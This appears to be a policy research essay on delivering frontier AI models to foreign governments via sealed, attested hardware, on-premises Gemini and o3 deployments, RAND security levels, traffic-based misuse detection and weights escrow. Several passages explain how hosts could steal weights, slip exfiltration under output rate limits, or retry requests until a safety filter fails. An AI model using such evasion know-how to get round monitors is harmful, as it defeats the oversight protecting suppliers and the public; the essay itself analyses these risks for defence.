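The recipient also has secrets to protect. A tax authority that uses a sealed machine gives its records to a foreign company's program, which runs in memory the authority cannot inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat hiding the weights from the host and hiding the host's data from the supplier as independent features, so a designer can include the first without the second.

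Their solution relies on the loader containing no secrets. It only decrypts and runs a model, so the supplier can safely publish its source code. The authority's engineers can read the code and confirm that it neither stores requests nor sends them elsewhere. They can then build the program themselves and check that its fingerprint matches the one in the attestation. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same program. Once the fingerprints match, the authority's computers can require an attestation before sending anything, and can encrypt each request so that only the checked program can read it.

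This is a stronger assurance than the contractual promise an ordinary API customer usually gets. But the recipient still has to trust the companies that make the processor and the AI chips, which in Google's machine are Intel and Nvidia. Both are American, so a government worried mainly about pressure from Washington has to trust two more companies that Washington could pressure.

The supplier can also build its own rules into the loader. Anthropic mentions two that it may need as models become more capable. One is a limit on how fast data can leave the machine, which works because answers are tiny compared with weights. For example, a limit of 40 kilobytes a second allows about 10,000 tokens of text a second, but a terabyte of weights would take 289 days to leave. The other is to run a request only if a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, has signed it. The machine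 would then enforce the supplier's usage policy inside the recipient's building, and nobody on site could make an exception.

### The cost in speed

This encryption slows the machine only slightly if the software is set up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. The server had eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. With the protection on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced answers about 1.5 per cent more slowly on four chips and about 3 per cent more slowly on all eight. The slowdown was larger on eight chips because more data passes between them, and the hardware encrypts that traffic too.

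Standard software did much worse, losing 30 to 40 per cent. Most of the avoidable loss comes from how the processor sends instructions to the AI chip. Each instruction takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protection routes it through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a language model and needs about 181 instructions for each step of its output. With the protection on, each step took 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single unit, each step took 1.04 times as long.

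A state that assembled its own sealed machines could therefore waste a third of its chips through poor configuration, which is a reason to buy a finished product. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure. Nvidia has reported similarly low overheads.

### Gemini on a connected server

Google's Gemini is the clearest example of a well-known closed model running on customers' premises. It runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud software for customers' own data centres. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (August 2025) reported that Gemini was generally available in an air-gapped version and in preview in a connected version.

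Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early customers whose feedback shaped the product: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, the Government Technology Agency, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other home-affairs services. It also lists KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company. Giving feedback is a small commitment and doesn't show how much government work now runs on the system. Still, such a machine should suit a state like Singapore, which is rich and has sensitive data but no frontier model of its own.

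The connected version runs on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Google Cloud specifies the configuration down to the power supplies. The customer buys and installs the server and gives Google its identification numbers, then a Google technician visits to set up the software. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, a form of trusted execution environment that covers a whole simulated computer.

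Attestation on this server is continuous. The machine must stay connected to the internet to keep exchanging a signal with Google, called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes. The customer must also subscribe to an Intel certification service and give Google the access keys.

A government with this machine owns the hardware and keeps its data at home, but it can run the model only while the internet connection, Google and Intel's service are all available. A damaged undersea cable or an order from Washington could stop the model. Compared with an API, the machine mainly adds confidentiality and gives the government hardly any more autonomy.

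The model was also old. In June 2026, Google Cloud's documentation listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google's faster and cheaper range. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) had announced a preview of the latest Flash models in April for connected customers with Blackwell chips. By July, Google's public services offered Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026). A customer restricted to the documented model was therefore about a year behind what anyone could use over an API.

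The size of the server may be part of the reason. Each deployment is a single machine with eight H200 chips, which have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. An open model as large as Inkling would fit only in compressed form. Google does not publish the size of its models. It may be unable to fit its largest model on one server, or it may prefer to keep that model in its own data centres.

### Gemini on a disconnected server

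The air-gapped version needs no heartbeat, since it has no connection to send one over. Sambi says it runs on special hardware supplied by Google, while connected customers use their own. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported at the end of October 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Flash had become generally available on it. By then its successor, 3.6 Flash, had been out for three months, and Google had released two Gemini 3.8 models in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities*). Disconnected customers were thus several months behind Google's frontier and still using its lighter Flash range.

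Customers can also get a disconnected Gemini from Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego. It began offering a preview in April 2026, again on a Dell server with eight Nvidia chips, and expected to make it generally available in June or July. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said the model sits only in memory that loses its contents when the power is off.

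According to Driggers, tampering has the same effect. If someone violates the protected mode, the machine switches itself off and records a marker of the violation. It will not work again until it has gone back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. To get a newer model, the customer can connect the machine briefly to Google over a private line. A customer that never allows outside connections can have the whole server replaced, and Cirrascale wipes the old one.

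The only evidence for these features is one interview with the head of the company that sells them. Cirrascale's (2026) press release from the same day confirms that Gemini is available in connected and air-gapped forms, but does not mention the tamper marker or that the model is lost at power-off. Driggers called the product "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, but neither he nor the press release named a version. Six months later, Google's own air-gapped product had reached only 3.5 Flash, so "full blown" probably means a complete copy of some Gemini model rather than Google's best.

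His account is technically plausible, though. If the machine holds its key only in protected memory, as in the workaround that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, cutting the power destroys the key and makes any encrypted copy of the model on the disks useless. Driggers did not explain how a disconnected machine gets its model back after an ordinary power cut. If it needs a private connection or a visit from a technician, a government would need very reliable backup power. It would also risk losing the model in a war or blockade, when power cuts are most likely and a technician would struggle to reach the machine.

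Google has also announced an arrangement in which a local company would run Gemini for a whole country or region. According to the Taiwanese news report *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate for governments and firms in Europe and elsewhere. The local operator can keep this cloud running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google, and can block software updates. If the 12 months also apply to Gemini, a European government would have up to a year to find a replacement after a break with Google, compared with half an hour for a customer with the connected server. In November 2026 Google had set no launch date, and it warned its partners that countries with strict rules, such as France, would have to approve the service separately.

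### Los Alamos, where the guards were human

OpenAI has also put a model on a customer's premises, but it had far more reason to trust that customer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced in January that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August the model was running on a classified network and scientists from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories were sharing it.

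These accounts describe the guards on the journey, a computer system with no link to the internet, and OpenAI's "careful and selective review of use cases", with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances. None mentions encrypted weights, a trusted execution environment, attestation or a heartbeat. Venado's AI chips belong to the same Nvidia generation as the H100, so a protected mode may have been available, and OpenAI may have used undisclosed technical safeguards. On the public evidence, though, OpenAI relied on the laboratory to guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets.

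OpenAI had good reason to rely on Los Alamos's armed guards and closed network. The lab has decades of experience keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services, and both parties are subject to American law. A foreign ministry could offer the same protections, but if the ministry itself decided to copy the weights, its guards would help it do so. Sealed hardware is meant to protect the weights from a host that may try to steal them.

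The laboratory got better terms than Google's customers. The o3 weights reached Los Alamos about a month after OpenAI released the model to the public in April 2025, and they ran on Venado, a machine with 2,560 AI chips instead of eight. The government could also decide where to use the model. It moved Venado to the classified network for weapons research, which cut off a number of other scientific projects. The owner of a connected Gemini server could not do this, because the model would shut down half an hour after losing its internet connection.

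A supplier can thus rely on trust in the host, on hardware, or on both, and it will probably release its newest models first to hosts it trusts. The evidence for this prediction is weak, because it comes from one laboratory in the supplier's own country, and nobody has published a comparable case involving a foreign government. Still, the case suggests that an ally hoping for a current model should offer something beyond a secure building, such as joint staffing or legal penalties for copying the weights.

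### What a recipient can change inside the seal

With the products on sale, the recipient can't change the model itself but can change almost everything around it. The recipient can write standing instructions, connect the model to its own documents, and build agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out a task in several steps. Lagonsin describes a search tool, in preview in October 2026, that lets analysts ask questions about text, audio and video held on the disconnected system. The tool finds the relevant passages and gives them to Gemini with the question, and both the index and the conversations stay on site. Cirrascale's software lets administrators decide which staff get priority and how much text each may submit at once.

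This is enough for many ministries. A model that can look up the current tax code will usually answer questions about it better than one trained on last year's version. Retrieval helps less with a language the model barely knows or a skill nobody has written down.

A recipient that needs to change the weights can run an open model alongside the sealed one. Google's air-gapped system also supports Google's open Gemma models and models from the French company Mistral. The recipient could freely tune one of these for its special task and use Gemini for general work. Google has also announced a gateway that sends each request to whichever model suits it best in cost, speed and accuracy.

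Fine-tuning Gemini itself inside the seal would be more useful, but neither Google nor Cirrascale advertises it, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design. The same components could still support it. The government's computers would check the attestation, then encrypt their training examples so that only the protected environment could read them. A training program that both sides had inspected would train a low-rank adapter on the examples, then encrypt the adapter with the government's key.

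Running the tuned model would require the supplier's key for the weights and the government's key for the adapter. Neither side could run the model alone or read what the other had contributed. Anthropic has said it is exploring systems in which other parties check the trusted code and manage their own key servers, which is roughly what the government's half would require.

The loss of speed would be tolerable. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, training on eight chips ran 10 to 13 per cent more slowly with the protection on. Encrypted traffic between the chips caused nearly all of the slowdown. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, since training requires storing many intermediate results as well as the weights. A server with just enough memory to run a model may not have enough to tune it.

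The supplier would also have to restrict what the recipient could program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the software in the protected environment to do nothing with the weights beyond what inference requires, and training requires much more. Anyone who could run their own training code next to the weights could write code that copies them out, so the recipient would probably have to choose from a few fixed methods. Reinforcement fine-tuning would fit these limits well because the grader can stay outside the seal. The model's answers leave the machine anyway, the recipient's own computers score them, and only the scores go back in.

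The supplier could check for misuse without seeing the training data by running an auditing agent like Egler and colleagues' inside the environment and having the training program withhold the adapter if the risk score was too high. The auditor is a large model too, so either it would need space on the same server or the sealed model would have to audit its own tuned version. False alarms would also be harder to resolve. If a government set one off by tuning the model on a minority language, it could prove that it had done nothing wrong only by showing the supplier the data it had bought the sealed machine to protect.

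## What can the supplier no longer prevent or see once the machine is abroad?

Once a sealed machine is in another state's building, the supplier cannot be sure of stopping that state from copying the weights. If the machine is air-gapped, the supplier also cannot see what people use the model for. The hardware now on sale protects well against a hacker on the network or a dishonest administrator, but much less well against a government that owns the building, can take the machine apart, and has years to try.

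### Whom the hardware can stop

Chip makers developed trusted execution environments mainly for cloud computing. Cloud customers rely on the provider to guard the building, but worry about an intruder who takes over the provider's software or an employee who abuses their access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a strong attacker of this kind, who controls the network, the disks and all software outside the protected environment. They list physical attacks among the risks a system inherits from its hardware.

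Chip makers do not promise to prevent physical attacks on their processors. In 2025 researchers demonstrated such attacks on the protected memory of several generations of server processors. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks of this type are out of scope for its products, and AMD takes the same position on its own. Buyers can easily get the opposite impression. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American think tank RAND, passes on one company's description of such hardware as "tamper-proof against physical access".

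The industry's stated aim is also modest. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry association, wants to ensure that reading protected data is "not an economically or logically viable attack", a definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt. Whether an attack is economical depends on what the attacker gains. A frontier model might justify the cost of a specialist laboratory even if customer records would not, because the state could otherwise have to spend billions of dollars to train its own.

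RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* judges that probably only large organisations that attack hardware regularly, including skilled states, develop the expertise for such attacks. A small state without a suitable laboratory could still lend the machine to an ally that has one. One successful attack would be enough, because the supplier cannot recall a copied file.

The machine may also fall into the hands of people who overthrow the government the supplier trusted when it signed the contract. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, according to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

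The limit on how fast data can leave the machine also becomes less effective over time. It is a backup in case the host finds a flaw in the software and can send the weights out disguised as answers. At 40 kilobytes a second, sending out a terabyte takes 289 days. A host can wait that long, whereas an intruder would struggle to go unnoticed.

RAND also points out that a thief could keep only 4 bits of each weight and still have a model that works fairly well. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, stealing that copy would take 72 days. For some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities, which would cut the time to 18 days. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about whether such limits are worth having.

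### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Copies of the weights only on a few monitored systems |
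| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, company insiders | Two people to approve sensitive code, monitoring of users' requests, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, confidential computing, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices, eight independent layers |

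A layer counts as independent only if the organisation's own security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. At SL4, the trusted execution environment itself must include protection against physical attack. SL5 adds mathematical proof that key hardware components behave as designed, strict limits on who may supply the hardware, and the same level of security as top-secret intelligence. It also puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect a laptop to repair an urgent fault.

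The sealed machines on sale do not meet these requirements. Google's connected server uses confidential computing, which RAND considered not ready for production in mid-2024. This is progress towards SL4, but the server lacks the protection against physical attack. *Security architecture*, part of a new standard for SL5, finds that commercial AI chips are also not designed to resist physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an attack on that processor could expose the chip as well.

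The standard calls for chips that can do both themselves, with tamper protection around the parts where data is unencrypted. The goal is for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but *Open questions*, another part of the standard, lists the availability of suitable chips as an unsolved problem. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Official work on lower levels is also under way. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, put a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for securing AI data centres on the programme of a July workshop.

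Better chips would solve only part of the problem for a machine abroad. RAND's levels assume that the defender controls the premises and employs the guards and the people who supervise visitors and search for unauthorised devices. In a foreign ministry, all these people would work for the host, so none would count as a layer of security against it. The supplier would be left with the chip, the software and the encryption, well short of eight independent layers.

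However, if a supplier's own data centres are still at SL3, a capable state might find it easier to attack those than to open a sealed machine. In the 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group working on defences for the top security level, estimated that most frontier companies were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, doubted that market forces alone would get them to SL5. The sealed machine still adds to the risk, because an attack on the supplier's network can trigger alarms, whereas the supplier may never find out if the host tries to open the machine in its own laboratory.

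### Making theft harder

One remedy is a case that destroys the keys when someone opens it. Banks already keep their most valuable keys in small devices built on this principle, called hardware security modules, and RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI models. An AI server is much harder to enclose. In large clusters, each chip and its share of the supporting equipment draws 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts, so a machine with eight chips would give off roughly ten kilowatts of heat. The case would need openings for cooling, power and data that an attacker could not use.

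The case would also need batteries to keep its sensors working during a power cut. An overly sensitive sensor might destroy the keys after a small earthquake or rough handling during delivery, and the recipient would lose the use of its model until the supplier could replace the keys. A less sensitive one would let attackers do more before it triggered. RAND warns that the most capable states can defeat existing hardware security modules, so a case would make theft slower and more expensive but would not rule it out.

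Supplier staff on site could notice an attack while it was happening, but this is an expensive way to protect one server. Keeping two people beside it at all hours takes about ten employees, once shifts and holidays are included. The host government also has power over the staff. It can jail or expel them, and RAND's list of ways to obtain secrets includes bribery and extortion. Staff would probably be most useful against theft by a faction or a corrupt official, since the rest of the government would also want to stop it.

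Inspectors cost less and can look for signs of tampering, but only after it has happened. For SL3, RAND suggests sweeping the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month, but a host could start copying the day after a visit. Inspectors could not get copied weights back, so inspections work mainly as a deterrent. The contract would have to include a penalty that the host feared, such as losing access to all later models. Cirrascale replaces the whole server for customers that want no outside connection, and a supplier that did the same could examine the old machine in its own laboratory.

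The machine could also be housed in a third country that both sides trust. The recipient would send encrypted requests over a network, and neither the recipient's soldiers nor the supplier's government could easily seize the machine. But the third country would have the same physical access that the supplier wanted to deny the recipient, and its own intelligence service might want the weights. The recipient would also depend again on a cable and a foreign government. This arrangement suits a recipient that mainly fears the supplier reading its data, but it is a poor choice for one that needs the model to work during a blockade.

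The most dependable remedy is to keep the most dangerous models at home. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the company's models that need extra safeguards, shows that in November 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos models only to approved partners, while its Fable models were on general sale. The same division would not help much if Fable models were shipped abroad in sealed machines, because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, especially for hacking and biology. A thief could leave those safeguards behind if they are separate programs, or train them away if they are in the weights, and would then have much of what Anthropic withholds.

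A supplier should therefore choose which model to seal based on what its weights can do with every safeguard removed. One sensible limit would be the dangerous capability of the best open-weight model. Anyone can already download that model, so theft of a sealed model within the limit would add little danger. The recipient would want the sealed model only if it were better at useful work. A model could be more useful without being more dangerous, but one that is much better at writing software will probably also be better at finding flaws in it. Whichever rule the supplier adopts, it will have to test for dangerous skills separately from general ability.

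### Misuse that shows only in the traffic

A government can also misuse a sealed model without stealing it. API suppliers catch much of this misuse by examining what customers send. Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required business customers to let it keep prompts and answers from its most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each request in an espionage or extortion campaign may also look innocent on its own.

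The pattern of requests matters because a user can keep trying until one gets past the filter. Suppose that a filter lets through one forbidden request in a thousand, and that each attempt is independent. A user who can make 500 attempts has a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, and with 5,000 attempts success is almost certain. Closing the account after 20 blocked requests reduces the chance to 2 per cent, but the supplier can do this only if it can link the requests to one another.

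Anthropic predicted that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* says that Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while lawyers examined the rule, out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

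Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for ways to detect patterns without holding the customer's data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes one such system. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems examine the conversations together, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI can then decide whether to act, and a customer that appeals can choose to show OpenAI the conversations.

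Anthropic's version sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic needs to look at the records. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's automated systems search them for serious misuse and stolen passwords. More than 100 customers helped with the design, including banks whose rules restrict who may see certain documents. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta. Thirty-day retention was still the default that month, though eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models without it.

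Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank that wants to know if an employee or a thief is misusing its account. But if a government's own intelligence service is behind the misuse, the alert would go to the people responsible or their colleagues. OpenAI's approach is the better starting point for dealing with states because the supplier at least learns that something has happened and how serious it is.

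An air-gapped machine sends the supplier no conversations or alerts. If the group that used Anthropic's coding agent in a 2025 hacking campaign had run it on such a machine, Anthropic would have had no traffic to examine. The air gap would have stopped the model from breaking into computers on the internet itself, but the model could still have written the attack software, and a person could have carried that out of the building on a disk.

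### Checking requests inside the seal

A supplier's safety filters inside a sealed machine could also count blocked requests and lock the machine after too many, which would restore some of the protection that closing an account provides. But a host can test the filters for as long as it likes, and all the machine's users share one count. A ministry with thousands of staff will trigger some false alarms every day, so a limit high enough to avoid locking the machine during ordinary work would also let a patient attacker stay below it.

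An API supplier can update its filters the same day people discover a new way around them, but a disconnected machine stays vulnerable until a technician visits, the customer briefly connects it, or the supplier replaces it. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties of running safeguards inside protected hardware. The talk was about cloud services, where the supplier can at least reach the machine.

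A log inside the seal would allow the pattern of activity to be reviewed later. The machine could encrypt the log so that it opened only with one key from the supplier and one from the recipient, perhaps during an inspection. However, the host controls the power and the disks, so it could delete the log or restore an old copy of the disk to hide recent activity. If the hardware kept a count of entries that the host could not reset, the supplier could detect missing entries and treat the gap as a breach of contract.

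Recipients have good reason to dislike a log that the supplier can read. A sealed machine appeals to them partly because they can check that it keeps no readable copy of their requests, and the log would be such a copy. A foreign ministry's log might contain negotiating positions, the names of informants, or the weaknesses of the country's own networks.

Governments have another reason to be suspicious of a sealed American machine with a recording function. RAND recalls that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company whose cipher machines governments used to protect their messages. This gave the two services access to secrets from dozens of countries for decades.

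A summary in the style of OpenAI's alerts would expose less. Ten categories and five degrees of severity allow only 50 possible alerts, so each fits in a single byte. The recipient could read the month's list before an inspector carried it away on paper, and could confirm from the published source code that the machine had recorded nothing else. Even this list might reveal too much, because a run of severe alerts about hacking would suggest that the recipient had a cyber-attack programme or that its defenders were testing their own systems. The supplier could not tell which without seeing the requests.

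A recipient government with the right to inspect the code will want to know exactly what a filter records, but if it has a full copy of the filter, it can practise evading it elsewhere. The supplier could publish the program that runs the filter and writes the alerts while keeping the filter's weights encrypted, as it does with the main model. The recipient would then know what information could leave the machine, but not exactly what would trigger an alert.

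### OpenAI's terms for the Pentagon

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the American military with models for classified work. It kept the models in the cloud and gives safeguards as a main reason. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says that keeping the models in the cloud lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses these lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work with the government, and safety researchers with clearances stay involved.

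The company's second reason for refusing to put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, was that someone might use them in autonomous lethal weapons. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need such devices. This reason does not apply directly to a sealed server in a ministry's basement, but the first reason, about classifiers, does, because a supplier that cannot reach the machine cannot update its filters or check for itself what the model is doing.

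In the statement, OpenAI was publicly defending its own contract, so it had reason to present its safeguards at their strongest. It criticised competitors for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, but a supplier has little else to rely on when the machine is air-gapped and its filters are out of date. OpenAI had accepted an arrangement closer to this in 2025, when it delivered the o3 weights to Los Alamos.

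A foreign government could ask for the same terms the Pentagon has with OpenAI, with the model in a secure cloud and the supplier's cleared staff on hand. But it would then have to let a foreign company's employees and classifiers into its classified work. This was easier for the Pentagon to accept because OpenAI is an American company and the staff involved held American security clearances.

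## How would weights held in escrow work?

Holding weights in escrow protects a recipient state against losing access to a model. The state uses the model as usual, over an API or on a sealed machine, and a third party hands over a copy of the weights only if supply fails in a way specified in their contract. No developer is publicly known to have deposited a frontier model for another state. The closest precedents are software escrow, a promise Microsoft made to European governments, and a store of uranium in Kazakhstan.

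### Software escrow

A bank that runs its payments on a small firm's software is at risk if the firm goes bankrupt. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) describes the usual remedy as a contract between three parties. The firm, called the depositor, hands over its source code and the instructions for turning it into a working program. An escrow agent, or custodian, stores this material and gives it to the bank, the beneficiary, if a release condition is met. The bank may then use the code to keep its own system running but may not sell it.

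Escode, which sells escrow services, lists the usual conditions for releasing a deposit to the customer as the depositor becoming insolvent, no longer supporting the program, failing to fix a serious breach of contract, getting a new owner that protects the customer less well, or letting the deposit go out of date. Storage costs £1,400 to £1,850 a year, and checking that the deposit works costs from £1,500 to more than £15,000. Several customers can share one deposit, which would suit a group of states that use the same model.

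Anand says in *Source Code Escrow Clause* that the value of an escrow contract depends on whether the release conditions work when the customer needs them and whether anyone has checked that the deposit is complete. Both are harder to ensure for a frontier model than for source code.

Some escrow companies now advertise "AI escrow", but it rarely covers the model a state would most want. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lets customers recover the prompts, agents and workflows they have built if the underlying model disappears, so that they can move to another model. Escode's version can include weights, but if the seller's product is built on someone else's model, the deposit contains the keys to that model's API, which are useless once the model's maker has cut the customer off. A ministry could still use such a service to protect its own work.

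### Microsoft's copy in Switzerland

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland. If a court required the company to suspend its European services, chosen European partners would have the legal right to use the code to keep the services running. Microsoft said it was already making such arrangements for Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, two clouds that run its software under local control.

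The promise resembles escrow, but Microsoft named no independent custodian, and the announcement does not mention AI model weights. The trigger is also narrow and may not cover a case like the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, which followed a government directive, not a court order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Microsoft separately promised to fight an order from any government in court, but if it obeyed the order during the case, the partners might have no right to the Swiss copy.

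Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*, dismissed the package as "the appearance of meaningful action". He works for Cleura, a rival cloud company, but the gap in the trigger is visible in Microsoft's own text.

Other large suppliers offer less. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes the main programmes that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell to governments worried about dependence. These programmes include local data centres, disconnected clouds and adapted versions of ChatGPT, but none includes a deposit of frontier weights. OpenAI has said it does not aim to give countries models of their own.

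### What the deposit must contain

To use the model, the beneficiary needs the weights, the program that runs them, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads), the settings, and a list of compatible chips and software versions. Google runs its models largely on chips of its own design, so a deposit made for those chips would be no use to a ministry with Nvidia servers. The supplier would have to deposit a version tested on hardware the beneficiary can buy.

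The deposit should also include the supplier's safety filters, because otherwise the beneficiary would receive the model without the screening that applied before the weights left escrow. If the beneficiary has paid for fine-tuning, the deposit should include the resulting adapters too.

Escode's list also includes the structure of the training data and the training settings, so that a customer can rebuild or retrain its system. A frontier supplier will reasonably want to leave these out, because they would help the recipient train later models, which goes well beyond keeping an existing service running.

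Codekeeper updates its deposits every day. A frontier developer changes its weights less often, so it could make a new deposit within a fixed number of days of each public release. If the developer missed the deadline, the custodian could release the previous deposit, as ordinary software contracts allow.

### Checking that it is the right model

Escode offers several levels of checks on a deposit. The simplest confirms that the files are undamaged. At higher levels, an engineer builds the program from the deposit, rehearses a supplier failure, or tests whether an outsider could maintain the system using only the documentation. For AI systems, Codekeeper says it rebuilds the customer's system in an isolated environment and confirms that the models load.

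These checks show that a model runs, but a supplier could deposit an older or smaller model than the one it sells. The custodian could detect this by putting the same questions to the deposited model and the live service. If both should answer about 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, chance alone would typically separate their scores by about two percentage points, so a gap of six would be suspicious. The beneficiary should choose the questions and keep them secret, or the supplier could train a weaker model to answer them.

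Attestation could show more exactly whether the deposited weights match those the live service runs. If the service ran in a trusted execution environment, its signed proof could include a fingerprint of the weights, which the custodian would compare with the fingerprint of the deposit. A match would prove the files were identical without anyone reading them.

The custodian also becomes a target. Escrow agents ordinarily protect business software, but this one would hold weights that intelligence services want to steal. It would need security as good as the supplier's, unless it held only encrypted weights and someone else had the key.

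### When to release

An interruption in service is the obvious trigger for releasing the weights to a state, but the contract has to specify how long the interruption must last. The June 2026 restrictions lasted less than three weeks. A 14-day trigger would have given foreign governments the weights permanently because of a dispute that was nearly over, while a 30-day trigger would have left them without the models throughout. A better contract would release the weights temporarily after a few days, on terms that let the custodian end the release, and permanently only after many months.

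A supplier might agree more readily to release a model it is retiring, because by then the model earns little and open-weight models may have overtaken it. The supplier would still have to check that the old weights did not reveal too much about the design of its current models.

The hardest cases are those where each side blames the other. A supplier may cut off a government for using the model to attack hospitals, and the government may call the cut-off political pressure. A recipient that would rather own the weights has a reason to provoke a cut-off, for instance by not paying its bills. The contract should therefore require the recipient to keep paying into an account during any dispute.

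There was a similar argument about nuclear fuel. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years. A country that cannot get reactor fuel elsewhere can buy from this reserve. Under an early version of the plan, the agency's Director General would have decided whether a supply had failed for reasons that were neither technical nor commercial. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American think tank, doubted that he could, because the IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to judge who has broken them.

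The criteria the IAEA now publishes avoid much of this difficulty because they cover the disruption and the country's record and do not mention the supplier's motive. The right-hand column below adapts them to weights.

| Fuel bank criterion | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Exceptional circumstances have disrupted supply to a power plant | The service has been down for a stated number of days |
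| The country cannot get uranium from the market, another state or any other source | No other supplier or open-weight model can do the work |
| The latest IAEA report found no diversion of declared nuclear material | The latest inspection found no copying of weights |
| The IAEA's board is not considering any safeguards issue in the country | No misuse case is open against the recipient |
| A comprehensive safeguards agreement is in place | Inspectors have access to the machines that would run the model |

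The third criterion is the most useful to copy, because the IAEA reaches its conclusion in a routine report and does not have to investigate during a crisis. A custodian of weights could likewise certify each recipient once a year. The Director General makes the decision and keeps the board informed, so a single board member can't hold up a shipment.

The IAEA has outlined three layers that could secure a country's nuclear fuel supply. The first is the ordinary market, the second is back-up commitments from other suppliers and governments, and the third is a fuel reserve. A state could copy the second layer by paying another AI company to be ready to take over. This costs less than escrow and doesn't require sharing weights, but it fails if one government can order both companies to stop.

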